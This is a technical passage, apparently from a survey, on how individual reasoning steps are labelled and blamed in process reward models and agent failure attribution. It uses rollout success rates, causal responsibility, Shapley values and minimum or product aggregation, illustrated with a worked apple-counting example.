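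In the faulty apple chain, a first test after step 2 almost certainly produces a successful rollout, which narrows the search to steps 3 to 5. A second test after step 3 produces none in 43% of cases, so the search correctly stops at step 3. In the other 57%, at least one rollout corrects the mistake, so the search moves on to steps 4 and 5 and never returns to step 3. Luo and colleagues explicitly assume no false positives or negatives when they describe the search.

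*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes the usual way to label steps once the first error has been located. Every step before the error is labeled "correct", and every step after it "incorrect". If the search picks the wrong step as the first error, the steps between the true error and that one therefore get the wrong labels. For example, if the search stops at step 5, the PRM is trained on labels that mark both the incorrect subtraction 60 − 12 = 42 and the division after it as correct.

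OmegaPRM also keeps its rollouts. Those that end in a wrong answer are faulty chains themselves, and the method can search them for errors in turn. The result is a tree in which many chains branch off from shared openings. To choose the next rollout r from a prefix s, the method favours high values of

Q(s, r) = α^(1 − MC(s)) × β^(length of r / L),

where MC(s) is the success rate of the prefix and the constants are α = 0.5, β = 0.9 and L = 500 tokens. A wrong 500-token rollout from a prefix with a success rate of 0.875 scores 0.83, and one of the same length from a prefix with a rate of 0.125 scores 0.49. The formula thus prefers short failures from places where the model usually succeeds, on the theory that a PRM learns most from mistakes the model should have avoided. A second term steers the search towards prefixes it has rarely visited.

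For the same computing budget, Luo and colleagues obtained 15 million labelled examples with OmegaPRM, compared with 200,000 by sampling from every step. This 75-fold increase overstates the gain in information, because examples from the same search tree share much of their text. The team kept a random tenth of the examples for training.

A branching tree also offers several next steps after the same prefix, which allow a third kind of label, the pairwise label. If two such steps have success rates p and q, this label gives the first a probability of ½(1 + p − q) of being the better one. For 48 against 42 after step 2 of the apple chain, this is ½(1 + 0.975 − 0.10) ≈ 0.94. Unlike a success rate alone, the pairwise label depends on the effect of replacing one step with another. In the test with unexplained labels, it scored 64.2%, little better than the hard label.

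### PQM: ranking steps by estimated value

Hard labels treat steps 1 and 2 of the apple chain alike, although the success rate is higher after step 2. Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, object that labelling each step separately ignores how the steps of a chain depend on one another. Their Process Q-value Model (PQM) learns an order instead. They define the value of a step as the log-odds of success after it, ln(p/(1 − p)), and prove how these values must be ordered for an ideal policy. Each further correct step raises the value, each further wrong step lowers it, and all wrong steps lie far below the starting value. The invented rates for the faulty chain have this order:

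step 5 (0) < step 4 (0.05) < step 3 (0.10) ≪ start (0.70) < step 1 (0.75) < step 2 (0.80).

The proof relies on an average like the one for 48 and 42. The success rate of 0.80 after step 2 includes the risk that the completer will get the subtraction wrong. Once the chain contains the correct subtraction, that risk is gone and the rate rises to 0.975. By the same reasoning, another wrong step removes a chance to recover. Li and Li assume that the ideal policy is much more likely to follow a correct prefix with a correct step than with a wrong one, and that it succeeds more often from correct prefixes than from wrong ones.

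The proof assumes that each next step is either correct or wrong and that every correct step has the same success rate. The crate-by-crate plan doesn't fit the theorem, because the plan is valid but lowers a weak model's chance of success, while under the theorem a correct step always raises the value. The theorem describes an ideal policy, which would presumably handle the half-filled bags, but rollouts come from real models that may not.

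To rank steps, PQM also needs an estimate of where the first error is, as Jia and colleagues note. In their comparison, they took that estimate from the Math-Shepherd labels. Ranking changes what a PRM learns from these labels but doesn't correct mistakes in them. If one lucky rollout causes the false subtraction in step 3 of the apple chain to be labeled "correct", the theorem's order places it above both the plan and the multiplication.

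### Why a success rate is not a verdict on validity

Some of these mistakes come from sampling too few rollouts, but others would remain even if researchers knew every success rate exactly. Zhang proves that comparing rollouts from the same restored starting point gives an unbiased estimate of a step's effect, but only for a particular reference step, continuing policy and way of checking the answer, none of which affect whether the step is valid.

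A correct prefix can have a low success rate because the rest of the problem is hard. A flawless first line of a proof may still lead to failure 95 times in 100. Jia and colleagues describe this as blaming earlier steps for later errors. The plan in the apple chain has a success rate of 0.75, and all the failures come from mistakes the completer makes afterwards. Scoring each step by how much it changes the success rate removes much of this blame, since the plan raised the rate from 0.70 for the question alone, but the crate-by-crate plan would still count as harmful.

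The opposite mistake happens when a capable completer repairs a wrong prefix. If a strong model recovers from 42 in 60% of its attempts, at least one of eight rollouts succeeds 99.9% of the time, so the hard label is almost always wrong. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) points out that a rollout can also reach the right answer through flawed reasoning.

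The same prefix can therefore get different labels from different completers. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured this in *SCAN* with four Llama and Qwen models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They sampled eight rollouts from each step of the solutions in ProcessBench, and took the first step from which no rollout reached the right answer as the completer's estimate of the first error. They also sampled 16 complete answers to each question and called the share that were right the completer's "self-confidence", although this measures its success rate on the question and not how sure it is.

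Estimates that came too early were mostly on questions where the completer had a low success rate, as one would expect if it failed to finish correct prefixes. Estimates that came too late were concentrated on questions the completer usually solved when it was the more capable Qwen model, which could repair mistakes there, but were spread more evenly when it was the Llama model. On questions with high success rates, most estimates were right, and the wrong ones tended to be only a step or two late.

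A larger completer therefore reduces one kind of mistake and may increase the other. Wang and colleagues found that larger completers produced labels closer to human labels on GSM8K. The labels became markedly worse when the completer's training data left out the questions from their 160 test steps, and they concluded that a completer should be trained on the questions beforehand. This is risky because a completer that has memorised an answer could reach it from any prefix, valid or not.

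Zhang notes that feeding a written prefix back into a model doesn't restore the exact internal state the model had when it first wrote the text, which can add noise to the estimates. His remedy is to repeat nominally identical runs and measure how much they differ.

### Correcting the labels

To remove the questions most likely to produce bad labels, Luo and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each of 12,000 training questions and dropped every question for which all 32 were right or all 32 were wrong. But a question that the model solved once in 32 attempts stays in the data. If a valid first step leaves the model's success rate at about 3%, there is a 78% chance that all eight rollouts from that step fail and the step counts as an error.

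SCAN uses the completer's success rate on the question to adjust the labels themselves. Ding and colleagues first sample 64 or 128 solutions to each question. They keep right solutions to questions with a high success rate as correct examples without any further rollouts, because few of these contain errors. Only wrong solutions to such questions get eight rollouts per step. If c is the success rate after a step and C is the completer's success rate on the question, the label is

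- min(c/C, 1) for steps no more than two places before the first step with no success, and for all steps from there on
- 1 if any rollout succeeded, and 0 otherwise, for all earlier steps.

Suppose the rollouts for the faulty apple chain succeed six of eight times after steps 1 and 2, one of eight times after step 3, and never after step 4. Hard labels would be 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, which places the error at step 4, one step late. SCAN adjusts labels only up to two places before step 4, so step 1 keeps its label of 1. Step 2 gets min(0.75/0.70, 1) = 1. Step 3 gets 0.125/0.70 ≈ 0.18, so the false subtraction is no longer labelled correct. The limit of two places is based on the finding that late estimates are usually only slightly late. When Ding and colleagues set the limit to zero, which amounts to hard labels, or extended it over the whole chain, the PRMs were worse.

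Dividing by C is meant to make labels from different completers comparable. A correct prefix may have a success rate of 0.2 with a weak model and 0.9 with a strong one. If those are also the models' success rates on the question, both labels become 1. The divided label shows whether the chain so far has lowered the chance of success, so it is closer to measuring a change in the success rate than the rate itself. Dividing doesn't help when every rollout fails, because the label is still zero. It also lowers the label of the valid crate-by-crate plan if that plan halves the success rate.

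Ding and colleagues report that a 1.5-billion-parameter completer was enough, and that SCAN needed 6% of the computation of ordinary rollout labelling. In their tests, PRMs trained on the uncorrected labels soon overfitted to the noise, and both parts of the correction improved the result. The method assumes that most questions in the data are fairly easy for the completer, so it helps least on difficult problems, where sound step labels would be most useful.

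Another remedy is to filter the rollout labels using a language model as a judge. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models* asked the judge which step was wrong and kept only the solutions where the judge and the rollouts agreed on the location of the error, which left about 40% of 860,000 samples. A PRM trained on these samples found errors far better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set.

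The judge also makes mistakes, so the rollouts weren't necessarily wrong in all of the other 60%, where the two disagreed. But the result suggests that the judge supplied most of the information about validity and that the rollouts mainly helped to discard doubtful cases. The procedure also relies on more than final answers, because the judge must already be able to recognise a bad step.

### The success rate as a guide to the next step

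Wang and colleagues defend their definition on the grounds that the purpose of reasoning is to reach a well-founded result. This is a good defence when a model still has to decide how to continue. The standard plan for the apple problem and the crate-by-crate plan are both valid, so a perfect judge of validity would have no reason to prefer either. But if the completer succeeds 75% of the time after the standard plan and 40% after the crate-by-crate plan, the success rates give a clear reason to prefer the standard plan. They can provide such a reason even when the difficulty lies in the model rather than the mathematics.

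The changes in the rate have a similar justification. Their sum over a chain is the outcome minus the starting rate, which is fixed for a given question. A policy that maximizes this sum therefore also maximizes the number of right answers. Li and Li derive a more general form of this result from an older theorem about reward functions. Some reinforcement learning methods use such changes as advantages.

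This defence holds only if the completer is the model that will continue the chain, or one much like it. Success rates from a weak completer would steer a strong model away from ambitious but sound plans, and those from a strong completer would lead a weak model into plans it can't carry out. In the Math-Shepherd experiments, LLemma-7B produced the labels, while the solutions to be ranked came from models with up to 70 billion parameters. Those solutions were also complete, so there was no next step to choose. A low success rate at an early step of a finished chain reflects a risk that later steps may have avoided.

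Success rates also go out of date when the model changes. Before Wang and colleagues trained the policy further, the Math-Shepherd reward model picked better answers on MATH than a majority vote did, but afterwards it picked slightly worse ones. They suspect the reward model was no longer strong enough for the improved policy. Labels based on an older model's success rates may also have contributed, but the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

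## Causal attribution when several steps are responsible

A success rate measures one step at a time, but a chain can fail because of errors in two steps. Suppose step 5 of the faulty apple chain also wrongly gives the price as $3 a bag, so the chain ends with $21. In the table, each single repair leaves the other error in place, and the later steps use the new number.

| | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
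|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 60 − 12 = 42 | 42 ÷ 6 = 7 | 7 × $3 = $21 |
| Repair step 3 only | 60 − 12 = 48 | 48 ÷ 6 = 8 | 8 × $3 = $24 |
| Repair step 5 only | 60 − 12 = 42 | 42 ÷ 6 = 7 | 7 × $2 = $14 |
| Repair both | 60 − 12 = 48 | 48 ÷ 6 = 8 | 8 × $2 = $16 |

Courts use the but-for test to decide whether an act caused some harm. By this test, a step caused the wrong answer if the answer would have been right without that step's error. In the original faulty chain, step 3 passes the test, because repairing it turns $14 into $16. In the new chain, no single repair gives $16, so neither error is a but-for cause. A developer who tried one repair at a time and looked only at the final-answer label would conclude that both errors were harmless.

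### Actual causation and degrees of responsibility

Halpern and Pearl's definitions of actual causation keep the but-for test but apply it after changing or fixing other parts of the situation. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) compares three versions. Roughly, the original version counts an error as a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some suitable change elsewhere. With the correct price, the answer would have been $14 or $16 depending on step 3, so the false subtraction is a cause. The misread price is also a cause by the same reasoning.

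In Halpern's modified version, other variables can be held fixed only at their actual values. With the price held at $3, repairing step 3 gives $24, which is still wrong, so neither error is a cause alone. The two errors together form one cause. Halpern observes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause under this version.

Holding variables fixed also matters when repairing one error would have led to another. Suppose the model reads the price correctly and ends with $14, but would have misread the price if it had reached 8 bags. Repairing the false subtraction in step 3 would then have led to $24, which is also wrong, so the subtraction fails the but-for test even though it is the only error in the chain. With the price held at its actual $2, the repair gives $16, so step 3 correctly counts as a cause under the modified definition.

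Neither version separates an error from its consequences. If one variable is the number of bags, then "7 bags" is also a cause of the $21, or part of one, because changing it to 8 and the price to $2 gives the right answer, even though step 4 divided correctly. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refinement that considers how normal or typical each event is. That could favour the false subtraction over the valid division as a cause, but someone must first judge which steps are abnormal, and in mathematics that is close to judging which are invalid.

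Causation in these definitions is all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a degree of responsibility, which equals

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the event. A but-for cause has k = 0 and responsibility 1. In the two-error chain, each error needs one other repair before it matters, so each has responsibility 1/2. In their own example, a candidate wins an election 11–0. Five votes would have to change before any single vote mattered, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. After a 6–5 win, it is 1 for each of the six.

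*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a game of counting triangles. A model based on degrees of responsibility predicted participants' judgments of responsibility better than a simple counterfactual model or a model based on how far off each player's count was. This gives some support to degrees of responsibility as a description of how people judge, although the players did not build on one another's results as steps in a chain do.

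Chockler and Halpern define an agent's "degree of blame" as its expected responsibility, given what it knows. Suppose a model writes 42 in step 3 and misreads prices in 20% of its attempts. Step 3 has responsibility 1 if the price is right and 1/2 if it is wrong, so its degree of blame is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.9, whether or not the price is right in this chain.

### Dividing the outcome with the Shapley value

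The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. Here the members are the errors, and the earnings are the right answer that repairing them would bring. Imagine making the repairs in a random order and crediting each one with the change it makes when its turn comes. An error's average credit over all orders is its share of the blame. With v(S) for the result of repairing the set S, 1 if the answer becomes right and 0 otherwise, the share of error t among n errors is

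φₜ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with t) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out t. In the two-error chain, the first repair never helps and the second always does. Each error comes second in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2.

The formula applies equally to the steps of a successful chain. Suppose the right apple chain needs all five of its steps, so that v(S) is 1 only if S contains every step. The only non-zero term for step t is the one where S holds all the other steps, and its weight is

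(n − 1)! × 0! / n! = 1/n.

When a five-step chain succeeds and every step was necessary, the Shapley value gives each step a fifth of the credit, as uniform attribution does. Uniform attribution is therefore the right way to divide credit for such a success, at least by the standards behind the Shapley value. Those standards don't justify it for a failure that contains valid steps. Repairing a valid step changes nothing, so that step gets no blame, and the incorrect steps share all of it.

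Responsibility and the Shapley value agree on the two-error chain but not in general. Suppose a sixth step checks the price against the question and wrongly approves it, when a proper check would have corrected it. Repairing the subtraction and either the price or the check gives $16, but repairing only the price and the check does not. Repairing the subtraction therefore corrects the answer whenever it comes second or third, which is in two-thirds of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. The other two errors get 1/6 each.

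| Chain | But-for causes | Responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 wrong | Step 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Steps 3 and 5 wrong | None | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Steps 3 and 5 wrong, check fails | None | 1/2 each | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Right, needs all five steps | All five | 1 each | 1/5 each |

The Shapley value is the only way to divide credit that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the whole outcome, so it assumes there is a fixed amount to divide. Degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to a fixed total, so five necessary steps can each have responsibility 1. Symmetry gives equal shares to steps that make the same difference to every set of other steps, so the first error can't get more blame just because it came first. The null-player axiom gives nothing to a step that never makes a difference, but whether a step makes a difference depends on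 what would replace it. For example, removing the plan might not hurt a strong model, but replacing it with a wrong plan would.

The fourth axiom, additivity, requires that when a score is the sum of two others, each step's share of it equals the sum of that step's shares of the two. This suits a reward that adds points for the answer to points for the layout. The first three axioms alone don't determine the formula. For the chain with the failed check, they require only that the price and the check get equal shares and that all three shares add up to 1.

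### Counterfactual Shapley credit

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, use the Shapley value to divide a reward among the actions of a reinforcement learning agent. They set four requirements:

- An action that has no effect on the outcome gets no credit.
- An action that has an effect gets some credit.
- If two actions have the same effects, the one that improves on a more likely alternative gets more credit.
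- If the alternatives are equally likely, the action with the larger effect gets more credit.

They claim to prove that the Shapley value meets all four, but their argument for the second has a gap. They infer that an action's credit is non-zero because one term in its sum is non-zero, although positive and negative terms can cancel. Suppose an apple chain contains two errors, 60 − 12 = 42 and a later count that is one bag too high, but still reaches the right answer of 8 bags. Repairing either error alone makes the answer wrong, and repairing both leaves it right. Each error makes a difference of 1 if it is repaired first and −1 if it is repaired second, so both get zero credit.

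Credit also depends on a baseline policy, which supplies the alternative actions. To value a set of actions, Li and colleagues replace them with actions from the baseline and simulate what would have followed. They keep the other original actions as long as the situation is the same as before, and reuse the original random events where they can. The set's value is the difference between the actual and simulated rewards.

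Their main example separates skill from luck. An agent's first action leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss decides, whatever the agent does afterwards. Suppose a random policy takes the skill branch and then the right last action, and the same policy serves as the baseline. Without discounting, replacing the first action with one drawn from the baseline lowers the expected reward by 1/4. Replacing the last action, or both, lowers it by 1/2. The Shapley formula therefore gives 1/8 to the first action and 3/8 to the last. On the luck branch, the last action gets zero, and the first gets 1/4 after a win and −1/4 after a loss, which average to zero.

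Changing the baseline can greatly change how credit is divided. In a small grid world called DoorKey, an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which takes 13 steps. With random actions as the baseline, all the steps got nearly equal credit because the agent needed all of them, as the 1/n result predicts. When the baseline was a policy that moved towards the goal but ignored walls, the steps after the door got almost nothing. Fetching the key, unlocking the door and the steps that this policy could not have made shared the credit equally.

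Li and colleagues prove that training on these shares leaves the best policy unchanged because the expected training signal is the same, so any advantage must come from a less noisy signal. In a skill-and-luck task with 100 steps, their method beat every other method tested when the rewards were noisy, but several matched or exceeded it when the rewards were not. In a second task, where the agent had to make up to 25 correct choices in a row, it needed fewer episodes than the other methods but not less simulation in total. All the test environments were small enough to list every situation in a table, and none involved a language model. The method also needs a simulator that can return to an earlier situation.

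Written reasoning would create a difficulty that the grid worlds avoid, because the situation in a chain is the whole text so far. Rewording one step puts every later step in a new situation, and the simulation has to write them all again. The value of a set of reworded steps then depends only on the earliest one, so the Shapley formula divides each change in the prefix success rate equally among the step that made it and all the steps before it. In the faulty apple chain with one error, the invented changes were +0.05, +0.05, −0.70, −0.05 and −0.05, which give Shapley values of −0.18, −0.23, −0.26, −0.02 and −0.01. The harmless plan and the correct multiplication together get most of the blame, because rewriting either would have given the model another chance at the subtraction.

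### Resampling single sentences

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured the influence of individual sentences in real reasoning text. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, a version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. From 1,000 MATH problems, they chose ten difficult ones that the model solved in 25–75% of attempts, and took one correct and one incorrect chain for each. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they compared the final answers of 100 rollouts that kept it with those of 100 that started just before it.

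Their measure of importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as two probability distributions move apart. Suppose a model reaches $16 in 80% of rollouts from before step 3 and in 10% of rollouts after it has written 42, and reaches $14 in all the others. The divergence is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) ≈ 1.36.

Some of the rollouts from before step 3 will produce 42 again, which lowers the divergence. Bogdan and colleagues therefore discard any rollout whose new sentence is too similar to the old one. If only the rollouts that produce 48 remain, and 97.5% of them succeed, the divergence rises to about 2.13.

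The result depends on what counts as a changed step. Bogdan and colleagues compare sentence embeddings and treat two sentences as different if their cosine similarity is below the median for all pairs, about 0.8. This works well for distinguishing a new plan from a paraphrase of the old one. But "60 − 12 = 42" and its correction, "60 − 12 = 48", are worded almost identically, so the filter could easily treat them as the same step and discard the most informative rollouts.

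Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt, including those where the model reversed an earlier conclusion, had the largest effects on the final answer, and calculations had smaller ones. An older method, which interrupts the chain after each sentence and forces the model to answer at once, ranked calculations highest instead. Both results can be true. Writing a result such as 48 changes what the model would answer if it had to stop there, but if the plan already made that calculation almost certain, the plan has more influence on the final answer.

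As a second check, Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one sentence and measured how its predictions for later sentences changed. The results correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 chains, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention targets direct effects, while resampling also includes indirect ones. Ten problems and one main model are a narrow basis for ranking sentence types in general, especially because the researchers selected problems on which the model's answers varied.

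Resampling also treats the two errors in the $21 chain differently. Rollouts from before step 3 rewrite everything after it, so the model usually reads the price correctly too, and step 3 appears to cause the failure by itself. Rollouts from before step 5 still contain the 42, and most would end with $14, so the success rate hardly changes at step 5. The divergence does register step 5, because $14 and $21 are different wrong answers. It measures how much a sentence changes the answer, but not whether the change is an improvement.

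### The decisive error in a failed run

Researchers who study agents (language models that act through tools such as web browsers) use a repair test that also favours the earlier error. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, apply it to systems where several agents divide a task. They call a mistake decisive if replacing it with a correct action would turn failure into success. If several mistakes qualify, they choose the earliest.

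Their definition leaves the actions before the repair unchanged and adjusts the later ones "to ensure correctness". In the two-error apple chain, repairing step 3 therefore also corrects the price, so step 3 is the decisive error. Repairing step 5 leaves 42 in place and still gives $14.

Taken literally, the same clause makes the first mistake decisive in almost every failed run, even if it did no harm. Suppose a chain writes a wrong total in step 2, corrects it in step 3 and fails only because it later misreads the price. Correcting step 2 and everything after it gives $16, so step 2 counts as decisive. Without the clause, step 2 would not count as decisive, but the two-error chain would again have no decisive error.

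The responsible step differs under other definitions. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) looks for the step at which failure becomes unrecoverable. If the model could still have noticed the 42 in step 4, the failure was not yet unrecoverable at step 3. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the decisive step from the origin, the earliest step where the run went off course in a way that led to the failure. In the chain with the harmless wrong total, the origin is the misread price.

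The Who&When dataset of Zhang, Yin and colleagues contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems on questions that require skills such as web research, so its results are not limited to mathematics. Three experts each spent 23 to 31 hours labelling the runs and marked 15–30% of their labels as uncertain before discussing them. The best method in the original tests identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

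*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher accuracy. In its method, one model turns the log into a graph showing which earlier results each part of the run used. Another model works backwards from a suspicious part, moving the blame to an earlier part only if it can confirm from the log that the error came from there. On the apple chain, this would move the blame from 42 ÷ 6 = 7 to the false subtraction. The table gives the share of runs in which each method found exactly the labelled step. Except in the 2025 figures, which *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites from the original study, no method saw the correct answer to the task.

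| Method | Automatically designed systems | Hand-designed system |
|---|---|---|
| Best original result, 2025 | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 reading the whole log | 46.4% | 22.4% |
| Influence graphs with GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 24.1% |
| Influence graphs with Claude Opus 5 | 55.2% | 29.3% |

The hand-designed system accounts for only 58 of the runs, so 29.3% means 17 correct steps. Two older methods reached the same figure with other models. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reports that the hand-designed system's runs average 51.6 steps, compared with 8.7 for the others. The paper's method links the steps through which agents handed work to one another. In four tests on Who&When and a larger dataset, it beat the most accurate rival by 1.84–3.26% while using 66–90% fewer tokens, although on Who&When the model could see the correct answer.

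Finding the agent responsible for a failure is easier than finding the responsible step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an older model, named the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-designed system's runs but the right step in only 6.9%. Those runs average 5.7 agents and many more steps, so a judge can blame the right agent for the wrong step.

Most of these methods read logs without rerunning the task, which limits what they can establish about causes. Zhang proves that the text, the action and the outcome may not be enough to determine even whether an action helped or hurt. In his example, an agent chooses between two actions according to a hidden condition and always succeeds. The logs would look the same whichever action were better on average, because they don't record what would have happened if the agent had chosen the other one.

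Some failures have no single error behind them. *RGDT-Bench* (2026), a test of decisions that follow written rules, examines right answers with incomplete justifications. Of 1,237 responses that misjudged a condition, 1,088 also failed in another part of the reasoning. The benchmark divides each such case equally among the parts that failed, as the Shapley value does when a right result requires repairing all of them. *Structural Baselines Matter* mentions studies according to which labelling a single step is ill-posed for many runs. Still, people can often agree on one. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators' agreement on the critical step was 0.91 for tasks averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for programming tasks averaging 120, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

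Some researchers avoid the problem by creating the errors themselves. *AgenTracer* (2025) corrupts one action in a successful run and keeps the example if the run then fails. Who&When Pro, which *ReCast* (2026) describes, contains 12,326 failures made in much the same way. Every labelled error in such a run is a but-for cause, since the run succeeded without it. The two-error chain cannot occur if the original run had no errors.

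Injected errors can also be easier to recognise. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a simple classifier based on word frequencies was right on 65.7% of the injected failures, compared with 48.1% for GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.1 did better on natural failures. Part of this difference arises because all the programming failures in that test were injected and most of the others were natural. But in a separate comparison limited to agent tasks, a turn's wording was a better clue than its structure only when the error was injected. A high score on injected errors may therefore partly reflect how the errors were written.

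## Weakest-link attribution: the rule and its premises

Every causal test depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise, whereas weakest-link attribution only requires judging each step as written. In the faulty apple chain, it assigns blame to the false subtraction and not to the plan or the multiplication, regardless of what a model might have written after those two steps.

Weakest-link attribution defines a chain as sound if and only if every step is valid. It also makes the empirical assumption that sound chains end in right answers and unsound chains in wrong ones. Checking the steps directly requires only the definition, but a method that learns from final answers also needs the assumption, which is often false on hard problems.

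### Lowest score, first error or faulty prefix

Write yₜ = 1 if step t is correct and 0 if it is not, and Y for the label of a chain with T steps. Then

Y = min(y₁, …, y_T) = y₁ × y₂ × … × y_T.

The minimum and the product are identical for labels of 0 and 1, and differ only when a PRM replaces those labels with scores in between.

We can learn much more about the steps of a sound chain than about those of an unsound one. If Y is 1, all five steps of an apple chain are correct, but if Y is 0, we can rule out only the pattern without errors, one of the 32 possible patterns of right and wrong steps. Y alone doesn't determine which step to blame, and researchers choose that step in different ways.

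One version of the rule assigns blame to the step with the lowest score. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses it in reinforcement learning, so that the lowest-scoring step alone determines the value of the whole answer.

Another version of the rule assigns blame to the first error. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) studies verifiers that read a chain and return the first faulty step, if there is one. It bounds the number of labelled chains needed to learn such a verifier when the set of candidate verifiers is finite or limited in complexity. It also describes a stricter kind of verifier, which accepts trusted reference solutions to most problems and never accepts a faulty chain, and proves that this kind can be learned if the set of possible reasoning steps is finite. The learner gets the location of the first error in the first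 case and solutions known to be correct throughout in the second, both of which provide more information than final-answer labels.

The remaining version labels every prefix from the first error onwards incorrect. Jia and colleagues adopt it because they consider the correctness of individual steps after an error ill-defined. A prefix label can change from correct to incorrect but never back, so the last prefix's label is also the chain's label.

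Suppose a PRM scores the steps of the faulty apple chain 0.98, 0.97, 0.45, 0.15 and 0.90. The lowest score belongs to step 4, the valid division 42 ÷ 6 = 7. If any score below 0.5 counts as an error, the first error is step 3. The prefix version marks the prefixes that end in steps 3, 4 and 5 as wrong. All three versions identify the chain as faulty, but choosing the lowest score blames the wrong step.

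In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) present REVEAL, a dataset of model-written answers to open-domain questions. They distinguish steps that state a fact from steps that draw a conclusion. After an invalid conclusion, they treat the correctness of later conclusions as undefined and leave those steps unlabeled. They still label conclusions that follow a factual error, so if a chain gives the wrong population for Texas and then correctly compares that number with California's, the comparison counts as valid.

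Even with these rules, the annotators often disagreed about steps that followed a mistake. Jacovi and colleagues examined 52 logical steps on which no three of five annotators agreed on a label. In 29% of them, an earlier invalid inference contributed to the disagreement.

### Minimum, product and mean

When a PRM gives the false subtraction a clearly low score, the blame each step receives depends heavily on which of the three common aggregation formulas is used. The scores below are invented, and the derivatives measure how strongly each step's score affects the chain score.

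| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Chain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step score | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.95 | |
| Derivative, mean | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Derivative, product | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Derivative, minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

The chain's mean score is 0.79, although its answer is almost certainly wrong. The minimum and the product are both low. The minimum assigns all the blame to step 3, and the product assigns about 61% to it. With the half-trained scores in the first section, the product assigned only about 42% to that step. As the scores approach 0 for one wrong step and 1 for all the others, the product's derivatives approach those of the minimum.

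The two formulas still differ when a chain contains two errors. Suppose step 5 also misreads the price and gets a score of 0.15. The product then assigns steps 3 and 5 equal blame, each about six times as much as any other step. Under the minimum, the two steps tie, and a tiny difference in their scores would decide which one gets all the blame.

The product and the minimum also treat chains with right answers differently. If the rule's claim holds, all five steps in such a chain are correct, so training should raise all five scores. The product raises all of them, the lowest one most, while the minimum raises only the lowest.

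In a long chain, the mean can hide an error almost completely. A chain with nineteen steps scored 0.98 and one scored 0.15 has a mean of 0.94, higher than the 0.90 mean of a chain with five steps each scored 0.90. The product (0.10 versus 0.59) and the minimum (0.15 versus 0.90) both rank the chain with the obvious error lower.

*PRISM* (2026), which uses step scores to rank model-written solutions, limits this problem with a separate verdict on the final answer. A verifier model marks each step before the last as correct, neutral or incorrect and then judges the answer. The chain's score depends on the proportions of these marks, but it stays below 0.3 if the verifier judges the answer incorrect and is at least 0.5 if it judges the answer correct. Correct steps therefore can't compensate for a wrong answer, as long as the verifier marks that answer incorrect. However, a chain with an invalid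 step still scores at least 0.5 if its answer is judged correct, whereas the weakest-link rule would reject it.

The choice between minimum and product seems to matter little for ranking finished chains. Lightman and colleagues define a chain's score as the probability that every step is correct, and compute it as a product. The product led by three problems in 500 when they counted neutral steps as positive, but the minimum led by two, 77.8% to 77.4%, when they counted them as negative.

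Later papers describe the usual practice differently. Cheng and colleagues write that earlier work, including Lightman and colleagues', typically used the minimum, but Lightman and colleagues used the product for their main results. Jia and colleagues write that researchers typically use the product for scores that are probabilities and the minimum for other scores.

### The probability that every step holds

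If a PRM's scores are accurate probabilities, they limit how likely the whole chain is to be sound. Let pₜ be the probability that step t is correct. Then, however the errors depend on one another,

1 − Σ(1 − pₜ) ≤ P(every step is correct) ≤ min pₜ.

The upper limit holds because the steps can't all be correct more often than the least certain one is. The probability that all the steps are correct equals the lower limit when the errors never occur together, so their probabilities add up. If the errors are independent, it is exactly the product of each step's probability of being correct.

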